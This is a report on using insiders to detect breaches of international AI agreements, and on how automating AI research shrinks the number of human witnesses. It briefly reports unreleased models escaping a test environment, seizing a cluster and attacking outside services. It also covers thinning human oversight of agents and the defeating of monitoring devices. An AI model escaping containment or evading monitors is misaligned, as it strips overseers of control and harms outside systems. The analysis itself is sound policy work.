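# Shrinking human workforces in automated AI research and the detection of treaty violations by insiders

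## How insiders could reveal a breach of an AI agreement

Governments that sign an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) will want to know whether the other signatories keep to it. They could learn this partly from insiders, the people who work for an AI project or supply it, including those who don't know what it is for. An engineer may see that a company is training a forbidden model, or an electrician may see a building full of AI chips that appears on no official list. Several published proposals for checking such agreements rely on these people, and on the assumption that a large AI project involves hundreds of them. That assumption may not hold for long, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research and engineering.

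### What an agreement might restrict

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of possible rules, ranging from mild to severe. States might have to test their most advanced models for dangers to international security, disclose how much computation went into each one, share access to their best models with other countries, or stop developing a model whose risks nobody can manage.

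*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the stricter proposals. It is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Its main limits apply to training runs, the computations that produce or improve AI models, often over weeks or months on thousands of chips. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP). The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft permits. The draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, since these yield stronger models from the same amount of computation.

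Limits on AI research depend more on insiders than limits on chips do. AI chips are expensive, specialized and made through a narrow supply chain that inspectors can follow, while an algorithm takes up almost no space. Scher and colleagues therefore propose policing research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Some rules may be unachievable. Detailed limits on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

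Rivals want verification because each has a reason to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A state that holds back while its rival secretly continues loses ground. Baker and colleagues point out that such a state may not gain safety either, because a rival's carelessly built system could escape human control or help terrorists obtain weapons, and the damage would reach the careful state too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists deterring violations and letting a party demonstrate its own compliance among the functions of verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to widen the scope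 for cooperation between the two countries, but say that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research and testing.

No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. The nearest steps between the United States and China are a planned channel for AI-related incidents and an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Wu (2026) reported the planned channel in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* after a September summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary announced the military understanding in November. Neither step limits the training of AI models, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would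 work.

### Six layers of verification

The proposals involve a verifier, the state or international body that checks whether a party keeps to the agreement, and an inspected party, the state or developer being checked. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the inspected party first declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it does with them. It could then cheat in four ways: by describing its work falsely, by describing it truthfully and hoping that nobody notices the breach, by running secret work on a declared cluster, or by building a cluster that it never declares. The scheme has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch all four kinds of cheating.

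| Layer | How it would detect a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the verifier may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
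| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips do, and the verifier reruns parts of what the party declared | Wide margins of error, and a need for separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations on purpose | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give violations away, for example through inconsistent answers | Depends on how well they lie |
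| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and computer intrusion | Adversarial, and hard for third countries to check |

The three technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until engineers have made substantial progress on them. The other three, which Baker and colleagues group as personnel-based verification, need little new technology, and states could start them at short notice. They also protect the technical layers, because defeating a monitoring device requires somebody to find a flaw in the hardware, open the server or slip an altered design into a chip factory, and any of those people could reveal what was done.

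In a whistleblower program, unlike an ordinary leak, the inspected party agrees beforehand to let its staff speak privately with the verifier about a narrow range of subjects, and nothing goes to the public. Paying whistleblowers can help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives them 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips contribute to. It paid about $600 million in 2023, which implies fines of $2 billion or more.

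In an interview, the verifier takes the initiative. Staff who have agreed on a false story must tell it consistently under questioning, and some may fail. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because of the potential for abuse.

National intelligence needs no consent from the inspected party. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to do so. Intelligence also depends less on a project's staff than the other two methods do, because an intercepted message can expose a project even if nobody working on it discloses anything.

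A cruder option is to put the verifier's own people inside the company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* calls this Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read, but not alter, their internal messages and work logs. The inspectors would owe the companies no loyalty, but they would see many company secrets, which the other schemes try to avoid.

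Researchers disagree about how well these methods would work. Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective and cite strong precedent, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Both reports assume that a capable state is cheating, so the choice of adversary doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it seems to depend on how relevant the precedents are. When an American regulator rewards a tip, the state is protecting an employee against a company, but under an AI agreement the state itself may be hiding the violation. Success at catching dishonest companies is therefore weak evidence that these methods would catch a state.

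### From observation to response

Suppose a state declares one of its clusters as a service that runs an approved model for customers, but part of the cluster is training a new model above the legal limit. An engineer who keeps the training software running could reveal the breach without knowing that anything is illegal. The engineer would only need to know how many chips the job uses and for how long, if the declaration gives different figures.

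Reporting a breach is hard for insiders when their employer or the state is watching. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from a camera behind the desk or a compromised computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose in-person conversations in a building that the verifier has secured. The agreement would require the inspected party to send relevant employees there at regular intervals, for visits of equal length, so that neither the trip nor its length identifies a whistleblower.

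The engineer reads the parts of the declaration that cover their own work, on a computer that holds the inspected party's files. Representatives of both sides supervise from where they can't see the screen or keyboard. The verifier never reads the declaration and takes only a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that shows whether it matches the one the state has submitted elsewhere. If the figures are wrong, the engineer can describe the discrepancy and say what should be examined more closely, but may not hand over models, data or code.

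At this point the verifier has an allegation, which could be false or even invented for the reward. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that someone can confirm independently. They also set out a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier can ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks at the suspect site, demand a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose partial penalties. Each step is more burdensome and risks more escalation than the one before. If the violation proves serious, the other states must decide how to respond, with options ranging from sanctions to abandoning their own restraint.

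The procedure can fail at the start, because the inspected party draws up the list of visitors and may leave out an engineer who knows about the violation. The verifier can compare the list with publication records and test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require, and any impostor could reveal the deception. But the verifier cannot see everyone, because the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS have around 100,000 employees each. And if a state has divided up the information well and chosen loyal people, every accomplice may lie. Baker and colleagues say they do not know whether incentives could overcome such a determined effort.

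MIRI's draft agreement emphasizes legal protection for whistleblowers. Its whistleblower article covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report in good faith, along with family members and close associates who help them or face danger because of the report. It protects reports of actual or planned violations, including concealed chips, undeclared data centers, banned research and false declarations. Member states must prevent retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, and confidentiality contracts are unenforceable against protected reports. States must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection and coordinate their safe transit. Mistreating a whistleblower also violates the agreement.

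Under the same draft, a credible report can lead to a challenge inspection of a suspected site. A majority of the agreement's executive council must approve the inspection, and the host country then has 24 hours to grant access. During those hours, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country unless the council changes the number.

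These protections are strongest for people who can leave the country. A government that is breaking the ban on training has little reason to respect the ban on retaliation, and it can stop the few engineers who know about the training from traveling. The supervised visits would still give such an engineer a private hour with the verifier, and a right to asylum would give them somewhere to go afterwards if the verifier can get them out.

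### Staff, witnesses and reporters

Personnel-based verification relies on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. Baker and colleagues estimate that large-scale AI development usually involves hundreds of people, based on the contributors developers list for their models. A state that intends to cheat will try to involve only a few people, vet them and watch them closely. That has been difficult because building an advanced model has required many skilled people.

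Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems capable of software engineering and AI research could reduce the number of people a project needs, making verification that relies on personnel less effective. They expect some human roles to persist even if machines can do all the engineering: leaders of the organization, workers who build and maintain data centers, and people who oversee AI systems in use, especially where rules require such oversight. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations.

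The people in these remaining roles would see different things. An undeclared data center is visible to construction crews, guards, suppliers of chips and power, and contract clerks. Far fewer people can tell that a declared project's description of its training run is false. Baker and colleagues name the researchers and engineers who contribute to the run, the officials who order or coordinate the deception, and the specialists who defeat any monitoring equipment. A technician who replaces cooling pumps does the same job whatever the chips are computing. Automating research would therefore mainly remove people who could recognize a false declaration.

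The size of the workforce is a poor guide to the chance of detection. A witness is an insider who knows enough about an activity to recognize that it may break the agreement, and only some witnesses are willing to report. The reporting rate is the probability that one witness reports a violation within a stated period. In a hypothetical example, a project employs 600 people, of whom 200 are witnesses, and the reporting rate is 2 percent a year, so the verifier can expect four reports a year. The project then builds new data centers and grows to 2,000 employees, while most of its researchers are replaced by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code editors. This leaves 20 witnesses, the only people who know what the main training run is for. At the same reporting rate, the expected number of reports drops to 0.4 a year, although the workforce has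 more than tripled.

Rewards, protection and fear affect how likely witnesses are to report a breach. The number of witnesses depends on automation and on compartmentalization, the practice of telling each person only what their task requires. It also depends in part on the verifier, since an engineer who knows a single fact about a training run becomes a witness by reading a declaration that contradicts it.

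## How far and how fast AI is replacing people in AI research

AI systems now write most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the mid-sized research tasks that staff give them. People still choose the goals and supervise most of the work. The companies' figures don't show research staffs shrinking. But each researcher directs far more work by AI systems than a year ago, and a project could probably manage with fewer people if it wanted to.

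### Research tasks that agents complete alone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. The follow-up estimated how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

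These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers who expect an agent to fail at a task will probably do it themselves, and then it isn't counted. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement could come from better choices about what to delegate. The figures therefore don't show that agents do 46 percent of OpenAI's research.

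AI agents' success varies widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The monitoring result matters more for verification, because the engineers who monitor runs are among the people best placed to expose a false declaration. If agents take over the monitoring, a project can do without some of those engineers.

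Longer tasks still often need human help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's use of agents is growing very quickly. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay, and $2,400 in October. That is two doublings in about two months, which fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Udinmwen put the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025.

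The company also compares the agents' running time with human working hours. Before June 2026, agents in the research organization ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and in October the average was 5.7 per researcher. This measure may exaggerate how much the agents contribute, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful.

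Agents have also replaced some conversations between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer colleagues may now hear about an experiment, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing the results and communicating them. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Share of output probably understates agents' contribution to planning, because a decision takes fewer words than a program.

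Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop." They said that the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, came from people, but that agents had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

### How much of the work AI leads

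IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to estimate AI's part in all its AI research, including work that staff don't delegate to AI. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI "leads," meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

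In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration between Claude and a person, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic weighted the tasks by the human time they take. Claude models graded AI's role in the tasks, so a shared tendency to overrate or underrate that role would distort the whole index.

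Every task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, but people see only a small part of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass about 50 of them to human reviewers.

AI's share of coding at Anthropic and Google has risen quickly. From 2021 to 2023, Anthropic's staff simply wrote code and documents on laptops, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By mid-2026, Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code entering Anthropic's production systems, and engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. At Google, AI generated 25 percent of new code in October 2024, 50 percent in fall 2025 and 75 percent in 2026. Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now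 written*.

These shares overstate the loss of human involvement, because a person can direct a change without typing any of it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The 88 percent figure is more useful than the 75 percent for counting witnesses, because anyone who steers a change has to know something about its purpose.

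Google DeepMind also reported no significant acceleration in its progress. It attributed the unusually strong results of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported on November 29 that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The term can mean AI that builds its successors alone, but the article uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug them. That weaker meaning is compatible with extensive human steering. Kavukcuoglu's statement is harder to reconcile with the laboratory's report of no significant acceleration, unless the situation changed in the weeks between them.

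METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the question at Anthropic for 11 weeks and then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team reviewed computing power, staffing data, employee surveys, about 15 interviews, and performance data on released and unreleased models.

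METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. The estimate depends on the choice of data and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

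### Whether research staffs are shrinking

A company whose researchers work faster with AI can keep all of them and make more progress, or keep its pace with fewer of them. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that it has mostly done the former.

If the agents' running time counts as work, the work at OpenAI has clearly grown faster than the staff. Within months, that time went from less than the researchers' own hours to several times as much. The automation reports don't show whether the staff itself grew or shrank. OpenAI's September report gives agent use per researcher but not the number of researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing information on AI's share of the research, oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power, but does not include headcount. These reports also cover only American companies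 and Google's laboratory, while an agreement between the United States and China would depend equally on how Chinese developers staff their projects.

Older evidence comes from the contributor lists that developers publish with their models. Baker and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of people on such lists, and counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the lists reflect how companies built models before they had the coding agents Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Codex, which OpenAI released that April.

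The range from 287 to 1,254 probably reflects different rules about who gets credit as well as different amounts of work. If a company began to credit people more generously, its newer lists could grow even if its core team had shrunk. A long list also doesn't imply that many people could have witnessed a violation.

Even rapid automation may not reduce staff numbers at first. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. Headcount could stay high or rise as long as some necessary activity, such as setting research directions, still depends on people.

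Suppose a research result takes 100 hours of work, of which only ten require human judgment. Once agents do the other 90, a researcher can produce ten times as many results, and a company competing with rivals has good reason to hire more researchers. If agents later learn to do the last ten hours, the company may need almost no researchers. Staff numbers could therefore keep growing until shortly before they fall sharply, and a verifier that waited for a decline might get little warning.

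A state hiding a violation may accept slower progress to keep its staff small. The relevant staff size for such a project is the minimum needed to do the work, which may be far smaller than what a competitive company chooses to employ.

OpenAI's survey of 101 people gives a rough idea of how far a team could shrink. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, which suggests they consider six people with agents about as valuable as ten without. The question was hypothetical, and nobody tested whether the smaller teams would cope. It also concerned a typical team, whereas a state could pick unusually capable people and give each far more computing power.

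### Measurements that would reveal a loss of witnesses

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five use experiments, such as testing AI systems on research tasks or checking whether a company's oversight would catch an agent that sabotages its work. Two use staff surveys, three use records of daily operations and four use information about the organization. Companies already run many of the experiments. The results can give early warning that AI could replace researchers, but they don't show whether it has done so.

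The metrics in this table come closer to measuring how many people are still involved.

| Metric | What the company would record | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Whether the team behind a training run is getting smaller | May stay high until shortly before full automation |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on hands-on research and on directing or reviewing AI | Whether people still run experiments themselves | Requires intrusive tracking software |
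| AI in high-stakes decisions | How much AI influenced decisions such as launching a training run | Whether people still make those decisions | Relies on staff, who may understate AI's role |
| AI permissions | Which actions agents may take with and without human approval | Whether a large run could start without anyone approving it | Needs regular updates from many teams |
| Capital share of spending | Spending on computing as a share of all research spending | Whether machines are replacing paid staff | Also rises when a company simply buys more chips |

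Headcount is the most direct of these measures, if companies break it down by team. Chan and colleagues would leave out business and legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Otherwise, hiring in sales could hide the loss of nearly everyone who trains the models.

The list of agents' permissions could give an earlier warning than headcount. For example, an agent that once needed approval from an engineer and a manager might now be allowed to start a large training run alone. Headcount wouldn't change if both kept their jobs, but neither would have to know about the next run. Time records could show a similar change if researchers stop monitoring runs and spend their days reading agents' summaries.

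Chan and colleagues designed the 14 metrics to track the pace of AI progress and how well people oversee it, and none directly measures how many people know what a particular training run is for. A verifier would have to infer that number from several metrics together.

Companies have published some of this information voluntarily. OpenAI's November report has sections on how researchers divide their time and on the cost of agents relative to human labor. Governments may learn less about headcount than about other metrics. Chan and colleagues list four promising metrics for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, the distribution of computing power, and the capital share of spending. They leave headcount to companies and to third parties, who can estimate it from public sources such as LinkedIn.

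A cheating party could falsify any of these reports. Headcount would probably be one of the harder figures for a commercial company to fake, because its employees have public profiles and former colleagues. In a military program with no public staff, a verifier would have little to compare the figures with.

### Forecasts, and why they differ

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its previous goal, an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would also work under human supervision. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

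Other forecasts range from less than a year to about six years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. METR's simple forecasting model predicts that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

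These forecasts don't all describe the same event. OpenAI's automated researcher would still have a supervisor, and even a project with 99 percent of its tasks automated could need people for the rest. Machines may be able to do most research years before a project can run with almost no human witnesses.

Many people inside the companies expect full automation soon. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." According to the letter, the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. The signatories can see internal progress that outsiders can't, but they are likely to be more worried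 than their colleagues who didn't sign.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, assessed each claim. It found empirical support for the first, though with considerable uncertainty, and judged that the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. In one of Anthropic's experiments, AI systems and two human researchers spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The AI systems improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. However, IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. It added that progress on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work.

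IFP concluded that the uncertainty justifies preparation. In its version of "pacing", the government would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move resources to safer work only if they crossed a threshold. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more skeptical about the pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They argue that human and organizational change will limit how fast AI affects society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

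The argument that organizations adapt slowly to new tools seems weaker for AI companies than for the rest of the economy. A hospital or a bank may take years to change its procedures, but AI companies build the tools and can redesign their own work around them. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while use outside the company was lower and more uneven.

The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is harder to dismiss. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on well-defined tasks, and the systems in the experiment on the AI safety problem had a score they could try to raise. Neither tests whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem when nobody has defined success. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can handle vaguer work. Over eight months, its models rapidly improved at tasks from its technical staff that lacked a clear specification and required choosing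 between approaches. But OpenAI's researchers still complained in the fall about their agents' judgment.

Safety problems could also slow automation. In July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it further restricted its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. The computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the decline by shifting work to other models. Restrictions on a single model may therefore delay automation only briefly.

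If Kapoor and colleagues are right about open-ended work, AI companies will keep some people to set goals and judge results for years after agents take over most of the engineering. Those people would be few, but they would be more likely than most of today's staff to know why a training run is happening.

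## What research staff still know about a training run

Staff learn the purpose of a training run by being told or by working it out from what they handle. Project leaders who intend to violate the treaty can choose whom to tell and give everyone else a false story. They have less control over what staff work out, because an engineer who prepares the data or repairs a crashed job sees facts that may not fit the story. Automation takes over much of this hands-on work but leaves the people who give the orders in place, so it mainly reduces what staff can discover on their own.

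### How work on a run reveals its purpose

A large run starts with a proposal. Its author explains what the new model should be able to do, how much computation it needs and why it should get chips that other teams want. Colleagues who debate the proposal learn all of this. At OpenAI, people still decide which runs to approve, so somebody has to read the proposals. But if an AI agent drafts the proposal and a manager approves a one-page version, fewer people debate it, and the manager knows only the run's stated purpose.

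The staff who allocate chips know the size of a training job, which can be enough to recognize a violation even though they may know nothing about the model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement in about 29 days. Anyone who knows how many chips a job used and when it ran can do this calculation. If an agent schedules the jobs and its supervisor sees only that 94 percent of the cluster was busy last month, nobody sees how large any single job was.

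The choice of training data gives the best clues about what a model will be able to do. A team that collects thousands of working attacks on software knows that the model may learn to break into computers, whatever the project is called. An AI agent's summary might list the same material as "security data, 8 percent of total," which could equally describe data for a model that defends computers.

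Engineers who write the training code learn which earlier model the run starts from and what behavior the training rewards. Baker and colleagues expect them to notice if the inspected party lies about a model's origin or its test results, or designs a computation to fool the verifier. The starting model and the rewards may take up only a few lines of a large codebase, and an engineer who asks an agent to make the job run faster may never open the files that contain them.

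At launch, somebody has to combine the model, the data, the chips and the schedule, so the whole run is easiest to see then. Launch is also easy to automate, because a person can approve a job by its name and number without looking at the settings.

Monitoring then goes on for weeks. Chan and colleagues describe it as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions. An engineer who repeatedly restarts a failing job learns how big it is, how long it has been running and whether the model is improving. If an AI agent does the monitoring, the engineer hears only about faults that the agent couldn't fix, and may not remember a smooth run.

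Finally, the people who test the model learn what it can do. Someone who tries out a supposedly ordinary model for an afternoon may discover an ability that nobody mentioned. A table of scores reveals less because it covers only the abilities somebody chose to test.

Summaries can mislead people even when the agents are honest. If an agent's instructions call a job a routine test, its report will probably use the same label and omit details that don't matter for the task. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives a similar example, in which someone changes a safety test to skip three cases and describes the change as removing unreliable tests. A reader can't tell from the description whether that is true, and has to check who approved the change, whether anyone had recorded the fault, and whether better tests replaced the old ones. In the example, the change turns out to be legitimate.

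### Which roles agents could take over

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about each type of violation, but they don't rate how easily AI could replace those employees. The table gives ratings for violations on declared clusters, based on what companies report about their agents. The roles that AI could replace most easily come first.

| Role | What these people could notice | How easily agents could replace them |
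|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers on a legal project that the party alters to hide a violation | Records of their project don't match the work they did | Easily for coding, monitoring and analysis |
| Researchers and engineers on the forbidden run | False claims about the model's origin, abilities or tests | Easily for the same tasks, less easily for choosing what to try |
| Staff who oversee or manage the cluster | Busy chips that no declared job explains | Fairly easily for scheduling and finding faults |
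| Specialists who defeat monitoring devices | The deception itself | Partly, since physical tampering still needs people |
| Lower-level managers who coordinate the violation | Orders that contradict the declaration | Partly, since smaller teams need fewer managers |
| Senior executives, advisers and government officials | The whole plan | Hardly at all |

The people who are hardest to replace are probably also the least likely to report a violation, because they ordered it or agreed to it. By contrast, an engineer whose legal project serves as a cover never chose to take part and may have no loyalty to the plan. Losing such engineers would hurt the verifier more than losing the same number of officials.

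There are few of these specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and that perhaps a handful of groups are very good at attacking hardware. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verifier could identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report violations. This would become less useful if AI systems learned to do their work. Given the possible hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra models, a state may soon need few human experts to attack monitoring software.

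### Whether people still understand the work

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as agents take over research, employees may lose the "ground-level context" they need to report misconduct. Chan and colleagues write that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose their detailed knowledge of systems and code, and may give agents instructions without watching what the agents do.

But automation could also let some people see more of a project. A specialist at a large company might spend months on one part of the data pipeline and never see the rest. A researcher who directs agents might handle the data, code and tests in a single week, and so has a better chance of noticing if they don't fit together. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once. It doesn't say whether those agents usually work on one project, which could give the researcher this wider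 view, or on several unrelated ones.

Agents also leave better records than people do. Chan and colleagues note that agents' logs and written reasoning make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. An engineer who changes a setting may never write down why, but if an agent makes the change, an employee with access to its logs could look up the reason months later.

Nobody could read all of these records. Lermen's *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 40 hours a week would get through roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth of the output. If computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, that share would fall to about one millionth by 2030. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking an automated process after the first few results prove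 correct.

The volume of text is a bigger obstacle to finding a subtle flaw than to learning what a run is for, because most of the text would be intermediate reasoning and a single accurate settings file could reveal the purpose. The harder problem is that an employee must suspect something before they go looking. Searching also leaves a record, which a cheating employer could watch for.

People at the leading companies say they read much less code than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects several such statements. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." His comment comes from a statement about the risks of AI, so it may not be typical. A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read the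 first one's output, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Company procedures are changing in the same direction. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, where people intervene only for exceptions. On the fourth, Claude itself starts most of the agents.

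Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review each other's changes. They examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter from 224 organizations, and compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. A person other than the author still reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no detected trace of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight.

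By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46 percent for other changes. The typical regular contributor's code output almost tripled over the same period, so the drop is about what one would expect if reviewers wrote as many comments as before while the amount of code grew.

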